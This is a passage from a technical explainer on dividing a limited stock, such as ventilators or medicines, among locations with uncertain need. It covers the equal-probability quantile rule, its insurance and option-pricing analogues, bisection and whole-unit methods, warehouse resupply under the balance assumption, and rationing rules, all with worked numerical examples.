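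If the budget K is within the possible range of S^c, the level τ and the best allocation cannot both be non-unique. If several levels fit the budget, the quantiles at each of them add up to K, and Cheung and colleagues show that the best allocation is then unique. If there are several best allocations, K is strictly between the sums of the lower and upper quantiles at one level, and no other level fits. With 15 ventilators, for example, there are several best allocations, but τ must be 0.6.

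### Very small and very large budgets

The least possible value of S^c is the sum of the locations' least possible needs. If the budget is smaller than this, nothing is wasted as long as no location gets more than its least possible need. For the flat forecasts, with Town A between 80 and 120 and Town B between 20 and 180, the sum is 100. With a budget of 80, the planner can send Town A anything from 60 to 80 units and Town B the rest. Expected unmet need is 120 in every case, which is the expected total need of 200 minus the budget. Chen and colleagues give this solution and the one for very large budgets, where every location gets its greatest possible need and the surplus can go anywhere.

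In the example, the two towns' greatest needs add up to 300, so a planner needs at least 300 units to guarantee that both have enough. A planner with 330 can put the 30 left over wherever they are easiest to store. If Town B's need is highest exactly when Town A's is lowest, their total never exceeds 260, so an oracle can always cover it with 260 units.

Between the two extremes, Cheung and colleagues show that every best allocation gives each location an amount between its least and greatest possible need. If no forecast includes negative need, the rule never produces a negative allocation, and the planner can drop the constraint x_i ≥ 0 altogether. (With unequal costs, as in Hadley and Whitin's problem, it can still come out negative.)

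The village with a 95% chance of needing nothing is therefore less of an exception than it seemed. Its τ-quantile is zero for every τ up to 0.95, so the rule gives it nothing at those levels. If the village joins Towns A and B and the planner has 250 units, the towns still get 110 and 140. The village starts to receive units once the budget passes 282, the amount that gives both towns a 95% chance of having enough. Suppose that, if the village needs anything, its need is equally likely to fall anywhere up to 40 units. With a budget of 290, Town A gets 117 units, Town B gets 168 and the village gets 5.

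Forecasts with a lump at zero can also handle unequal harm. Suppose again that a missing unit does half as much harm in Town A as in Town B. Cheung and colleagues would replace Town A's need with one that is zero half the time and follows the original forecast otherwise, and count every missing unit equally. This works because halving the probability of a shortfall has the same effect on the expected total as halving the harm. Town A's new cumulative distribution is almost flat at 0.5 from zero to about 70 units. With 150 units, Town B gets its median need of 100 and Town A gets the remaining 50, the same split the general formula gave for unequal harm.

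### The quantile rule in insurance

Dhaene and colleagues call the equal-probability rule the quantile allocation principle when an insurer uses it to divide its capital K among business units. They derive it by requiring each unit's capital to be as close as possible to its loss, measured by the expected absolute difference. For a fixed K, this is equivalent to the planner's problem, because the absolute difference between need and stock is the shortfall plus the leftover, and the totals of these two rise and fall together. When flat stretches in the forecasts leave several allocations tied, the principle breaks the tie by setting every unit's capital the same fraction of the way from its lower to its upper quantile. For the two clinics with 15 ventilators, that fraction is a quarter, and the split is 6.5 and 8.5.

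Suppose that two units have independent losses of 100 ± 10 and 100 ± 40, and the firm holds enough capital to cover its total loss with a probability of 99.5%, the standard in the EU's Solvency II rules. The firm needs 306. On their own, the units would need 126 and 203 to reach 99.5%, or 329 in total. The quantile principle gives them 121 and 185, so each unit's capital covers its loss with a probability of 98.3%. Pooling the losses saves the firm 23, and the units share the saving by both moving from 99.5% to 98.3%.

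Many other allocation methods use correlation. The covariance method, for example, allocates more capital to a unit if its losses tend to coincide with the firm's. Applied to the 106 of capital above expected losses, it gives the first unit 6 and the second 100, compared with 21 and 85 under the quantile principle. Correlation is more relevant to an insurer than to a planner because an insurer's capital stays in one pool. The allocation is mostly bookkeeping, used for example to compare the units' returns. A unit that exceeds its share can draw on what the others have not used, but a town that runs out of ventilators can't draw on another town's unused ones.

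Correlation also affects the quantile rule if the firm counts only the outcomes in which its total loss exceeds K. Dhaene and colleagues show that the best allocation then equalises the units' probabilities of having enough, given that the total exceeds K. For Towns A and B with 250 units and independent needs, this rule would give Town A about 97 units and Town B about 153, because total need rarely exceeds 250 unless Town B's need is high. If the towns' needs moved in lockstep, it would give them 110 and 140. A planner should be wary of this objective when stock can't move between towns, because it ignores every week in which one town runs short while the other has enough spare stock to cover the shortage. For independent needs, it raises expected unmet need over all weeks from 4.17 units to about 7.

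Cheung and colleagues show that the equal-probability allocation stays optimal for a planner who considers only the bad cases in each town. Suppose the planner minimises the sum of each town's average shortfall in the worst tenth of its cases, a measure that insurers call Tail Value-at-Risk. Splitting 250 units into 110 and 140 is still optimal, but so is any split that gives Town A between 99 and 113 units. In the worst tenth of cases, Town A needs at least 113 units and Town B at least 151, so both towns use every unit they receive under any of these splits.

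Financial traders also use the rule. A basket option pays the amount by which the total value of several shares exceeds a fixed sum K. Its seller can cover the payout by buying an option on each share that pays the excess of the share's price over some x_i, as long as the x_i add up to no more than K. This follows from the inequality that began the proof, with share prices in place of needs. Chen and colleagues show that the cheapest such cover sets every x_i at the same quantile level of the distributions that market prices imply. When the distribution functions have flat stretches, several covers can be equally cheap.

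In a fourth version of the problem, people pool their losses and divide the bill afterwards. Dhaene, Robert and colleagues (2023), in *An axiomatic theory for comonotonicity-based risk sharing*, study a rule that puts the actual total loss in the place of K and charges each member the quantile of their own loss at the shared level. They prove that it is the only rule with three properties:

- each payment depends only on the total loss and the members' loss distributions,
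- correlations between the losses do not affect the payments, and
- if the losses do move in lockstep, everyone simply bears their own.

The paper calls the result fair in terms of solvency because, if each member had set aside exactly their payment, all would have had the same chance of covering their own losses. It acknowledges that the result is not actuarially fair, meaning that members' average payments differ from their average losses. In one of its examples, each of three members loses either 1 or nothing. If there is one claim, the member with the highest probability of claiming pays for it, whoever made it. If there are two, the two members with the highest probabilities pay.

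Suppose the claims are independent, with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%. The first member then pays 0.50 on average against an expected claim of 0.30, the second pays 0.10 against 0.20, and the third pays less than 0.01 against 0.10. Similarly, a planner with one unit to send to one of three locations with these probabilities of needing it would send it to the first.

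## Computing the allocation from a forecast

When the forecasts are normal, exponential or uniform, a formula gives the best allocation. For most other forecasts, the planner has to search for τ, the probability level at which the locations' quantiles add up to the budget K.

### Halving the interval

Zhang and colleagues find the price λ by bisection, which repeatedly halves a range of prices. Gerding and colleagues do the same with τ, which is convenient because τ always lies between 0 and 1. Bisection has four steps.

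1. Start with an interval that is certain to contain τ, such as 0 to the largest F_i(K). No location can receive more than K, so none can have a higher probability of sufficiency than this.
2. Look up every location's quantile at the midpoint of the interval and add them up.
3. If the sum is K or more, keep the lower half of the interval. Otherwise keep the upper half.
4. Repeat until the two ends of the interval are almost the same.

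For Towns A and B with 250 units, the largest F_i(K) is practically 1. The first four rounds go as follows.

| Interval | Midpoint | Town A's quantile | Town B's quantile | Sum | Half to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 200.0 | upper |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 106.7 | 127.0 | 233.7 | upper |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 | 111.5 | 146.0 | 257.5 | lower |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.8125 | 108.9 | 135.5 | 244.4 | upper |

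The fifth midpoint is 0.844, where the quantiles are 110.1 and 140.4. Their sum exceeds the budget by half a unit. The exact answer is 0.841.

Bisection works because every location's quantile rises with τ, so the sum does too. If the sum at some level is below the budget, it is also below the budget at every lower level, so the planner can discard all of those levels. The forecasts can have any shape, and the shape can differ between locations.

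Twenty halvings narrow the interval to about a millionth of its original width, so even 3,000 locations need only 60,000 quantile calculations. An error of 0.0001 in τ changes the two towns' total by 0.02 units near τ = 0.84, but by 1.5 units near τ = 0.999. When the budget is large, it is therefore safer to stop when the sum is close enough to K than when the interval is narrow enough.

When a forecast's cumulative distribution has flat stretches, the sum of the quantiles can jump past the budget. For the two clinics with 15 ventilators, the quantiles add up to 12 at τ = 0.6 and to 24 just above it, so bisection converges to 0.6 without finding a level that gives 15. The planner can then do as insurers do and move every location the same fraction of the way from its quantile at the lower end of the last interval to its quantile at the upper end. Gerding and colleagues also had to add conventions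 for forecasts with gaps or lumps. They tested these extensively but left a rigorous analysis of the errors for later.

Faster methods exist for forecasts that have a formula for the price, as normal forecasts do. Patriksson and Strömberg (2015), in *Algorithms for the continuous nonlinear resource allocation problem*, compared several on problems with up to 30 million variables, and the running time of the main ones grew in proportion to the number of variables. The fastest first applies the formula without the lower and upper limits on each allocation. It then sets some of the allocations that break a limit to that limit and solves again for the rest, much as a buyer does after removing products with negative orders.

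### Forecasts that arrive as a list of quantiles

Forecasters often publish a few quantiles instead of a full distribution. The largest such collection for COVID-19 in the United States is the Forecast Hub, which a University of Massachusetts laboratory and the CDC set up in April 2020. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022), it gathered forecasts from more than 90 modelling teams. For each location and date, teams could submit 23 quantiles for hospital admissions and deaths, but only seven for cases, because they could also forecast cases for more than 3,000 counties.

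The 23 levels are 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, 0.975 and 0.99. The planner can add up the locations' quantiles at each level and find the two adjacent levels whose sums lie on either side of K. For Towns A and B the sums are 242.1 at 0.80 and 251.8 at 0.85, so with 250 units τ lies between these levels. Town A should therefore get between 108.4 and 110.4 units and Town B between 133.7 and 141.5, whatever the forecasts look like between the reported levels.

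To get one answer, the planner has to fill in the gap. A straight line between the reported quantiles gives 110 and 140 here. Gerding and colleagues instead use a monotonic cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through all the reported quantiles and never decreases. Their software, *distfromq*, first checks whether a forecast has the same quantile at several levels. If it does, the software puts a lump of probability at that value. In one of its examples, the quantile is 3 at every level from 0.3 to 0.7, so a need of exactly 3 gets a probability of 0.4. The software then fits the curve to the rest of the distribution.

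The list contains nothing about needs beyond its outermost levels, so the planner has to assume a shape for each tail. Gerding and colleagues use the bell curve that passes through the two outermost quantiles on each side. In the upper tail, the quantile that lies z standard deviations above the mean on a standard bell curve becomes a + bz, where

b = (q_0.99 − q_0.975) / (2.326 − 1.960) and a = q_0.99 − 2.326b.

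The assumed tails have no effect on the allocation when K lies between the sum of the locations' lowest reported quantiles and the sum of their highest. For Towns A and B with the Hub's levels, this range is 84 to 316 units. Outside it, the tails determine the split.

An example in the documentation of *distfromq* shows how much depends on the assumed shape of the tails. It starts from a lognormal distribution, which has a long right tail, and keeps only the nine quantiles at levels 0.1 to 0.9. It then rebuilds the distribution with lognormal tails (correct), normal tails (too thin) and Cauchy tails (far too heavy). Suppose this is the forecast for Town C, which has a median need of 55, and the planner divides a budget between Town C and Town A, whose full forecast is known.

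| Tails assumed for Town C | Town C's 0.99 quantile | Split of 300 (A, C) | Split of 500 (A, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal (correct) | 175 | 123, 177 | 138, 362 |
| Normal | 152 | 128, 172 | 163, 337 |
| Cauchy | 449 | 118, 182 | 122, 378 |

The 0.99 quantile varies by a factor of three, but the split of 300 units varies by only ten units, because the two allocations have to add up to the same budget. Using the wrong tails also raises expected unmet need only slightly. With 300 units, expected unmet need under the true forecast is 0.36 with the correct tails, 0.38 with normal ones and 0.42 with Cauchy ones. With 500 units the splits differ much more, but expected unmet need is below 0.05 in every case, because the units that the splits place differently are hardly ever needed.

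Underestimating a heavy tail is the worse mistake. If Town C's need had Cauchy tails, a planner dividing 500 units who assumed normal tails would meet about half a unit less need on average. Gerding and colleagues warn that the allocations can be badly wrong when τ falls in a tail of the wrong shape, and that such errors also cause trouble when a hub uses the allocations to score forecasters.

When the budget is very small, the allocation depends on the lower tails of the forecasts. Town C's 0.01 quantile is 17, but assuming normal tails gives 12 and assuming Cauchy tails gives −91. These errors do little harm, because nearly every unit of a very small budget gets used whichever town receives it.

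### Forecasts that arrive as simulated outcomes

Many epidemic models produce a forecast by simulating the future hundreds or thousands of times. One CDC example contains 100 simulated courses of flu hospitalisations, drawn from a set of 4,000. The planner can use these simulations, or draws, directly. An extra unit at a location is worth the share of draws in which need exceeds the allocation. To find the best split, the planner sorts each location's draws from smallest to largest, adds up the draws of the same rank across locations, and finds the rank at which the total reaches the budget. Each location receives roughly its draw at that rank.

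| | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North clinic | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| South clinic | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| Sum | 3 | 7 | 9 | 16 | 24 |

With 12 units, the budget falls between the third and fourth sums. The north clinic should therefore get 5 or 6 units and the south clinic the rest. Either way, the average shortfall is 3.2 units.

Sorting each clinic's draws separately loses the information about which needs occurred in the same simulation. *Model output*, a documentation page for forecast hubs, emphasises that draws may record such links between locations and that quantiles do not. The best split doesn't depend on these links, but the planner should keep the original draws to work out, for example, how often both clinics will run short at once.

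Researchers call this method sample average approximation because it replaces the expected value with an average over samples. They often apply it to records of past demand instead of simulations. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be* (2021) notes that for the newsvendor problem, the relative loss from not knowing the true distribution shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows, even in the worst case.

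For a planner with a fixed budget, a modest number of draws is usually enough. With 100 draws for each town, the standard error of Town B's 0.84 quantile is about 6 units, by the usual large-sample formula. The standard error of the split of 250 units is only 1.7, because a lower τ largely offsets any error that raises both towns' quantiles. On average, the sampling error in the split adds about 0.04 units to an expected unmet need of 4.17. With 4,000 draws, it adds 0.001. These figures cover only the error from using a limited number of draws, and the error in the simulation model itself may be much larger.

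Draws work less well for very large budgets. Once every location has enough to meet its highest draw, further units look worthless everywhere, and the planner again has to assume a tail. *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (2014) handles scarce data differently. It chooses the stock that does best under the least favourable distribution among those that pass a statistical test of fit to the samples. One of its test cases is a newsvendor problem with three items and a total capacity of 250.

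### Whole units

Ventilators come in whole units, so for small numbers the planner can skip the search for τ and hand out units one at a time, each to the location with the highest probability of still needing it. This is the RAND analysts' marginal analysis in the simple case where all units cost the same.

Suppose two clinics have Poisson needs with means of 1 and 3, and the planner has 4 ventilators.

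| | Worth of the first unit | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with mean need 1 | **0.63** | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Clinic with mean need 3 | **0.95** | **0.80** | **0.58** | 0.35 |

The first two ventilators go to the larger clinic (0.95 and 0.80), the third to the smaller one (0.63) and the fourth to the larger one (0.58), so the larger clinic gets three and the smaller gets one. The four ventilators meet an expected 2.96 units of need out of 4, which leaves 1.04 unmet. Giving each clinic two would leave 1.35 unmet, and giving all four to the larger clinic would leave 1.32.

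The probability of having enough ventilators is 0.74 at the smaller clinic and 0.65 at the larger. These aren't equal, but moving a ventilator in either direction would do more harm than good. A ventilator moved from the larger clinic to the smaller would go from a 0.58 chance of being needed to a 0.26 chance, and one moved the other way would go from 0.63 to 0.35.

Any division of K units takes K entries from a table like this one, so its total cannot exceed the sum of the K largest. The rule takes exactly those entries, because the entries in each row never increase from left to right and the planner never has to skip a unit to reach a better one. *Resource Allocation Based on Past Incident Patterns* (Van Lieshout, 2026) states the result in this form, adding that if two units at the same location are worth the same, the earlier one comes first.

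The equal-probability rule still holds in a weaker form, in which both clinics' allocations are the same quantile of their forecast need. No unit still to be placed is worth more than any unit already placed, so a single price separates the two groups, here any price between 0.35L and 0.58L. At 0.4L, a newsvendor would order 1 ventilator for the smaller clinic and 3 for the larger, and each order is the 0.6 quantile of that clinic's need.

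When units can't be divided, the split that makes the probabilities of having enough as nearly equal as possible is not always the best one, although Gerding and colleagues informally describe the solution that way. Suppose the planner has one ventilator. Clinic P has a 0.9 chance of needing exactly one and otherwise needs none. Clinic Q has a 0.6 chance of needing at least one and a 0.55 chance of needing at least two. If Clinic Q gets the ventilator, the probabilities of having enough are 0.10 for P and 0.45 for Q. If Clinic P gets it, they are 1 and 0.40, so giving it to Q makes the probabilities more nearly equal. But the ventilator should go to P, where it has a 0.9 chance of being useful, compared with 0.6 at Q.

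*The Greedy Procedure for Resource Allocation Problems* (Federgruen and Groenevelt, 1986) credits Gross with the first proof, in 1956, that the rule is optimal, and lists at least six later authors who rediscovered it. Fox, who worked at RAND, extended the analysis using Lagrange multipliers in *Discrete Optimization Via Marginal Analysis* (1966). He showed that handing out units this way produces undominated allocations, meaning that no other allocation does better without spending more. In Devins and Christensen's example with two parts at different prices, the buyer therefore had the best possible stock for the $6,200 spent after ten purchases, though not for the $6,500 available.

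When all units cost the same, no money is left over in this way, and handing out units in the same order gives the best allocation for every budget. A fifth ventilator would go to the larger clinic, and increasing the budget never reduces any location's stock.

Handing out units one at a time is slow when there are millions of them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Separable Convex Optimization with Linear Ascending Constraints* (2016) describes a faster method by Hochbaum, which hands out large blocks before smaller ones. *On a reduction for a class of resource allocation problems* (2020) lists a worst-case running time of order n log(R/n) for dividing R whole units among n locations. For a million units and 1,000 locations, that is on the order of 10,000 steps instead of a million. A planner can also combine the two methods in this section, using bisection to find a level at which the whole-unit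 quantiles add up to slightly less than K, then handing out the last few units one by one. The result is still exact because those quantiles include only the most valuable units.

The rule also works under some additional limits. If each district's lorry has limited capacity, the planner gives the next unit to the best location whose lorry still has room. Federgruen and Groenevelt show that this stays optimal whenever any two groups of locations that share a limit are either separate or one inside the other, as with districts within provinces. If the groups overlap in other ways, the allocation may not be optimal.

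It can also fail when single units are useless on their own. Van Lieshout studies fire stations in the Dutch region of Twente, where the aim is to keep the highest risk per vehicle as low as possible, and each vehicle needs a full crew. Suppose two equally risky stations have two trucks each, a truck needs six people, and 18 people are available. If each station first gets six people and the other six are then assigned one at a time, alternating between stations, each station ends up with nine. Only two trucks then have full crews, although 18 people could staff three. Van Lieshout's procedure avoids this by breaking ties in favour of the station whose next crew is closest to complete.

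## Allocating stock to warehouses that will be resupplied

Sierra Leone's medicines agency sends out stock every quarter, so each allocation has to last until the next expected delivery. Each allocation also adds to whatever stock remains from the last one. Many supply systems work this way, and both features change the planner's problem.

### Simpson's two theorems

Simpson (1959), in *A Theory of Allocation of Stocks to Warehouses*, studied how a central agency should distribute newly received material among several warehouses when it expects more on a known date and knows the statistics of their consumption. The paper appeared four years before Hadley and Whitin's textbook. Simpson, who worked for the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, proved a theorem for each of the two objectives he thought most common among managers. Clinton's (1968) London doctoral thesis, *Inventory Control in a Multi-Warehouse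 System*, sets out both theorems.

One objective is to minimize the expected cost of shortages when a warehouse that runs out gets no help until the next delivery and each missing unit at warehouse i costs c_i. Y_i is now the total need until that delivery. The best allocation makes c_i(1 − F_i(x_i)) the same at every warehouse. If a missing unit costs the same everywhere, every warehouse has the same probability of having enough, as with a single shipment. For normal forecasts, Simpson derived x_i = μ_i + kσ_i, with σ_i estimated from past forecast errors, which an agency can calculate from its records.

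Under the other objective, the agency sends an emergency delivery, at cost c_i, whenever a warehouse's stock falls to a reorder level r_i. Simpson assumed that no warehouse needs more than one emergency delivery between regular deliveries. The expected cost is then the sum of c_i P(Y_i ≥ x_i − r_i). If f_i is the probability density of need, the best allocation equalises the cost-weighted densities c_i f_i(x_i − r_i) across warehouses, rather than the probabilities.

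With equal costs and reorder levels of zero, the second objective is the expected number of warehouses that run out, the measure that Sierra Leone's designers rejected. Suppose warehouses serving Towns A and B share 250 units. Equalizing densities gives Town A 118 units and Town B 132, compared with 110 and 140 when probabilities are equalized. This lowers the expected number of emergency deliveries from 0.32 to 0.25, but if no emergency deliveries came, it would raise expected unmet need from 4.2 units to 5.0.

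With 150 units, the densities are equal at both the worst split (82 and 68, with 1.75 expected emergencies) and the best one (125 and 25, with 0.98), so a planner who finds a split with equal densities still has to check whether it is the best or the worst.

White responded to the paper in a three-page letter in the same journal, *Comments on a Paper on "Allocation of Stocks to Warehouses"* (1962). White's main criticism was that Simpson treated several important decisions as already made, including sending out all the stock at once. White thought it might be better to keep some back.

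### Stock that can't come back

When the next delivery arrives, some warehouses have used more of their stock than others. Schoenmeyr's MIT slides, *Centralized Ordering Policies in a Multi-Warehouse System*, give an example. Two identical warehouses start the week with 10 units each, and 8 more will arrive at the central depot. If the warehouses use 6 and 4 units, they have 4 and 6 left. The planner then sends 5 units to the first and 3 to the second, so both have 9.

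If the warehouses use 9 and 0 units instead, they have 1 and 10 left. An even split of the 19 units would give each 9.5, but the second already has 10 and the planner can't take stock back. The best available choice is to send all 8 units to the first, so the warehouses have 9 and 10.

Being off by half a unit does little harm, but the possibility makes the planner's problem much harder to solve. Stock sent to a warehouse this week may be stuck there next week, so the planner has to plan for both weeks now, and the best decision depends on the stock at each warehouse separately. With ten warehouses and 20 possible stock levels at each, dynamic programming requires computing the lowest expected cost for about 10 trillion combinations.

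The balance assumption avoids this by allowing negative shipments. Doğru, de Kok and van Houtum (2010), in *A numerical study on the effect of the balance assumption*, describe two equivalent versions. Warehouses can either return stock to the depot instantly and for free, or pass it to each other for free. In both versions, only the total stock in the system matters.

Clark and Scarf introduced the idea in 1960. They had solved the problem for a chain of stores, each supplying the next, by charging a store for the extra costs its shortages cause further down the chain. When a central store supplies several sub-stores, this charge depends on how the stock is spread among them. Clinton explains that they could get a single figure for the charge only by assuming that stock moves easily between sub-stores.

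Eppen and Schrage made the assumption explicit in the 1981 paper that Schoenmeyr's slides summarise. They called it the allocation assumption. Their depot holds no stock of its own, and each week it divides whatever arrives so that every warehouse has the same probability of running out when its shipment gets there. If shipments take l weeks, the stock at and on its way to warehouse i has to cover l + 1 weeks of need. For normal needs that are independent from week to week, it should equal

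(l + 1)μ_i + vσ_i√(l + 1),

where μ_i and σ_i are the weekly mean and standard deviation and v is the same for every warehouse. The assumption is that the planner can always reach these levels.

Federgruen and Zipkin allowed costs and forecasts to change over time and costs to differ between warehouses. They also showed that if shipments can be negative, a "myopic" allocation, which minimises expected cost only in the period when the shipment arrives, is optimal up to a further approximation. This works because a planner who can take stock back for free can correct this week's split next week, so the single-shipment rule applies each week.

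Taking stock back usually costs something. Clinton describes a 1958 model by Allen in which the planner should move a unit between stores only if the chance of a shortage at the receiving store exceeds the chance at the sending store by more than the transport cost divided by the cost of a missing unit. Suppose Towns A and B hold 125 units each and moving a unit costs a tenth of L. The planner would have to move 15 units to equalize the chances of a shortage, but the last four or so aren't worth the transport cost, so the planner should move 11.

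### Rules for sharing out a shortage

Many companies give each warehouse a target stock level and fill it up to that level at every delivery. When the depot has too little stock to do this, it needs a rationing rule. *Service performance of two-echelon supply chains under linear rationing* (Lagodimos and Koukoumialos, 2007) compares the main rules, all of which rely on the balance assumption.

Fair share rationing, which has been traced to Clark and Scarf, is another name for the equal-probability rule. It doesn't let a planner protect one warehouse more than the others, for example because it supplies a hospital.

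De Kok proposed consistent appropriate share rationing for this purpose in 1990. Each warehouse receives its own expected need plus a fixed fraction of the amount by which total stock exceeds total expected need. Fair share is the special case in which the fractions are proportional to the standard deviations, here 20% for Town A and 80% for Town B. A planner who wants to protect Town A could raise its fraction to 40%.

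Linear rationing, which van der Heijden introduced in 1997, divides the shortage instead. Each warehouse gets its target minus a fixed fraction f_i of the amount by which the combined targets exceed the available stock. The 95% targets for Towns A and B are 116 and 166 units, which together exceed a budget of 250 by 32. With the fair-share fractions, Town A gives up 6 units and Town B gives up 26, leaving them with 110 and 140. Lagodimos and Koukoumialos propose augmented fair share, which keeps these fractions but changes the targets to protect particular warehouses. In the table, Town A's target is 10 units higher than before and Town B's is 10 lower.

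| Rule | Split of 250 (A, B) | Chance of having enough | Split of 150 (A, B) | Chance of having enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair share | 110, 140 | 84%, 84% | 90, 60 | 16%, 16% |
| Consistent appropriate share, A takes 40% | 120, 130 | 98%, 77% | 80, 70 | 2%, 23% |
| Augmented fair share | 120, 130 | 98%, 77% | 100, 50 | 50%, 11% |

Consistent appropriate share assigns Town A 40% of any surplus or deficit, so it protects the town when stock is ample but not when stock is short. Augmented fair share protects Town A in both cases. Lagodimos and Koukoumialos mention that negative values of the excess cause trouble for consistent appropriate share, and the table shows one reason why.

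### When the balance assumption fails

Lagodimos and Koukoumialos also derive a condition for balance. Suppose that the depot holds no stock and that the warehouses were in balance a week ago. The rule asks for a negative shipment to warehouse i if

(last week's need at warehouse i) / f_i < (last week's total need) − (the delivery now arriving).

In Schoenmeyr's example each fraction is a half, total need was 9 and the delivery is 8, so the right-hand side is 1. The left-hand side is 0 for the warehouse that used nothing, so the assumption fails. It fails if some warehouse uses almost nothing in a week when total use exceeds the delivery, which is more likely with more warehouses and more erratic needs.

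Eppen and Schrage used simulation to estimate how often the assumption holds for identical warehouses with normally distributed needs. This table shows some of their results, as reproduced in Schoenmeyr's slides.

| Standard deviation of need, relative to the mean | Two warehouses | Four warehouses | Eight warehouses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66% | 43% | 20% |
| 67% | 86% | 73% | 54% |
| 50% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
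| 40% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The figures in the top row are questionable because a normal forecast whose standard deviation equals its mean has a 16% chance of negative need, and the paper doesn't explain what negative need means. When Schoenmeyr repeated the experiment for eight warehouses, the assumption held only 11% of the time. Lagodimos and Koukoumialos found much the same pattern as in the lower rows, and that keeping stock at the depot makes failures much rarer.

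Federgruen and Zipkin measured the cost of these failures by comparing the cost that the approximation predicts with the cost in long simulations. When the depot ordered every period, the average error over 42 simulations was 0.14%. When a fixed cost per order made it order less often, the error averaged 1.8% across all systems but one. In that system, five locations each had a mean need of 10, with standard deviations ranging from 0.1 to 3, and the errors were between 24% and 66%.

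Suppose two such locations each need 10 units a week on average, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 3, and 60 units must last three weeks. A planner who looks only at the first week gives each location 10 units and divides the remaining 40 in proportion to their standard deviations. The steady location gets 11.3 units and the erratic one gets 48.7. In the second week the steady location needs 10 units and has about 1.3, while the other has more than it could use in the remaining two weeks. Stock can't move freely between the locations, so the planner can't fix this in week two. The planner should instead equalise the probabilities of running out over the whole time until the next delivery, as Simpson did, and send 30 units to each.

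Doğru and colleagues ran the largest test of the balance assumption, covering 5,888 cases. In each case, they compared the cost under the assumption, which no real policy can beat, with the simulated cost of a workable policy based on the assumption. The gap reached 38.6% with identical retailers and 186.9% with two non-identical retailers.

For identical retailers, the gap was small whenever need was not too erratic, whatever the other settings. It was also small if stock reached the warehouse quickly and the retailers slowly, or if holding a unit at the warehouse cost very little compared with the extra cost of holding it at a retailer. Large gaps came mainly from very erratic need and a long wait for deliveries to the warehouse. The policy may still be good in those cases, because the true lowest cost lies at an unknown point between the two figures, but the results can't confirm it. The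 study cites a 2003 survey in which Axsäter says the assumption gives very good solutions in many situations, and a 2002 paper in which Axsäter and colleagues report a gap of 226.5% in one of 68 cases.

### Holding stock back

We can test Clinton's suggestion of keeping some stock at the depot with a small example. A planner has 30 units to supply two clinics for two weeks, until the next delivery. Each week, each clinic needs either 0 or 10 units, with equal probability and independently of everything else. The planner can send a second shipment at the start of week two, and it arrives immediately.

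Each clinic needs 0, 10 or 20 units over the two weeks, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the planner sends everything now, an even split of 15 each is one of the best allocations. Each clinic is then 5 units short a quarter of the time, so total expected unmet need is 2.5 units.

Now suppose the planner sends 10 to each clinic and keeps 10 back. Neither clinic runs short in week one. If only one clinic has used its stock, it gets the reserve, and neither runs short in week two. A shortage is possible only if both clinics used their stock in week one, which happens a quarter of the time. In that case they need 10 units on average in week two, and the reserve meets an average of 5.

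| Plan | Expected unmet need |
|---|---|
| Send 15 to each clinic now | 2.5 |
| Send 10 to each now and keep 10 back | 1.25 |
| Send 5 to each now and keep 20 back | 5.0 |
| An oracle | 0.625 |

Holding 10 units in reserve cuts expected unmet need in half. An eleventh unit at a clinic is useful only if that clinic needs stock in both weeks, which has a 1/4 chance. A unit in reserve can go to whichever clinic has run out, so it has a 3/8 chance of being useful. A reserve of 20 is too large because it leaves the clinics short in week one. With only 20 units in total, the planner should hold no reserve, because the tenth unit at a clinic has a 3/4 chance of being useful over the two weeks and a unit in reserve has at most a 1/2 chance.

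The equal-probability rule still gives the best split of the stock that goes out in one shipment, but it doesn't determine how much should go out. Holding a reserve helps here only because transport is fast. If shipments took a week, the planner would have to send the second one before seeing the first week's needs.

Federgruen and Zipkin's model puts a figure on the value of waiting. Their depot holds no stock, but it fixes the split only when an order arrives, L weeks after placing it. For J locations with independent needs and the same weekly standard deviation σ, the variance that determines the expected shortage is

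σ²[LJ + (l + 1)J²].

Each week before the split adds Jσ² to the variance, because the planner can still send stock wherever it is needed, whereas each week after the split adds J²σ², as if the locations' needs were perfectly correlated. With ten locations, σ = 10, a four-week horizon, and total stock equal to total expected need, fixing the split at the start gives a standard deviation of 200 and an expected shortage of about 80 units at the end. Waiting three weeks reduces these to 114 and about 45. These figures rely on the balance assumption.

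Later papers study how much stock a warehouse should hold back and when to release it. *Stock Allocation in a Two-Echelon Distribution System* (1988) models a warehouse that tops up identical retailers to a fixed level between deliveries, and shows numerically that it is worth keeping at least some of the stock at the warehouse. *Two-Interval Inventory-Allocation Policies in a One-Warehouse N-Identical-Retailer Distribution System* (1993) considers a warehouse that ships only twice per cycle. Each shipment should balance the retailers' stocks, and two shipments at well-chosen times do about as well as four at equal intervals.

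McGavin's dissertation, *Determining inventory allocation policies in a one-warehouse R identical retailer distribution system*, analyses the same kind of system by assuming infinitely many retailers, which removes most of the randomness from total need. It proves that at least one optimal policy never raises the level to which it fills the retailers as the cycle goes on, and that at least one never lengthens the intervals between shipments. Clinton had already argued in 1968 that sub-stores should reorder at lower stock levels as the next large delivery approaches, because waiting for it may be cheaper than making a small delivery.

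*Lower Bounds and Heuristics for Supply Chain Stock Allocation* (2012) also lets the number of retailers grow without limit. The retailers' best target levels then fall from one period to the next, and the plan leaves no safety stock at the warehouse when the new delivery arrives. A method based on this solution, but designed for a finite number of retailers, outperformed the 1988 method in numerical tests.

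## What the rule leaves unequal, and when its assumptions fail

Every allocation so far was chosen to keep the total number of missing units low, regardless of who goes without. With 150 units, Town A gets 90 and Town B gets 60. Each town then has a 16% chance of having enough, but Town A can expect to meet 89% of its need and Town B only 57%. Gerding and colleagues list the neglect of fairness as an important limitation of their version of the problem.

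### Equal chances, unequal shares

The probability of sufficiency measures how often a town runs short, but not how badly. The share of its expected need that a town meets is

E[min(Y_i, x_i)] / E[Y_i],

or 1 minus the expected shortfall divided by the expected need. With 90 and 60 units, the expected shortfalls are 10.8 units in Town A and 43.3 in Town B. Someone in Town B who needs a unit is therefore four times as likely to go without as someone in Town A.

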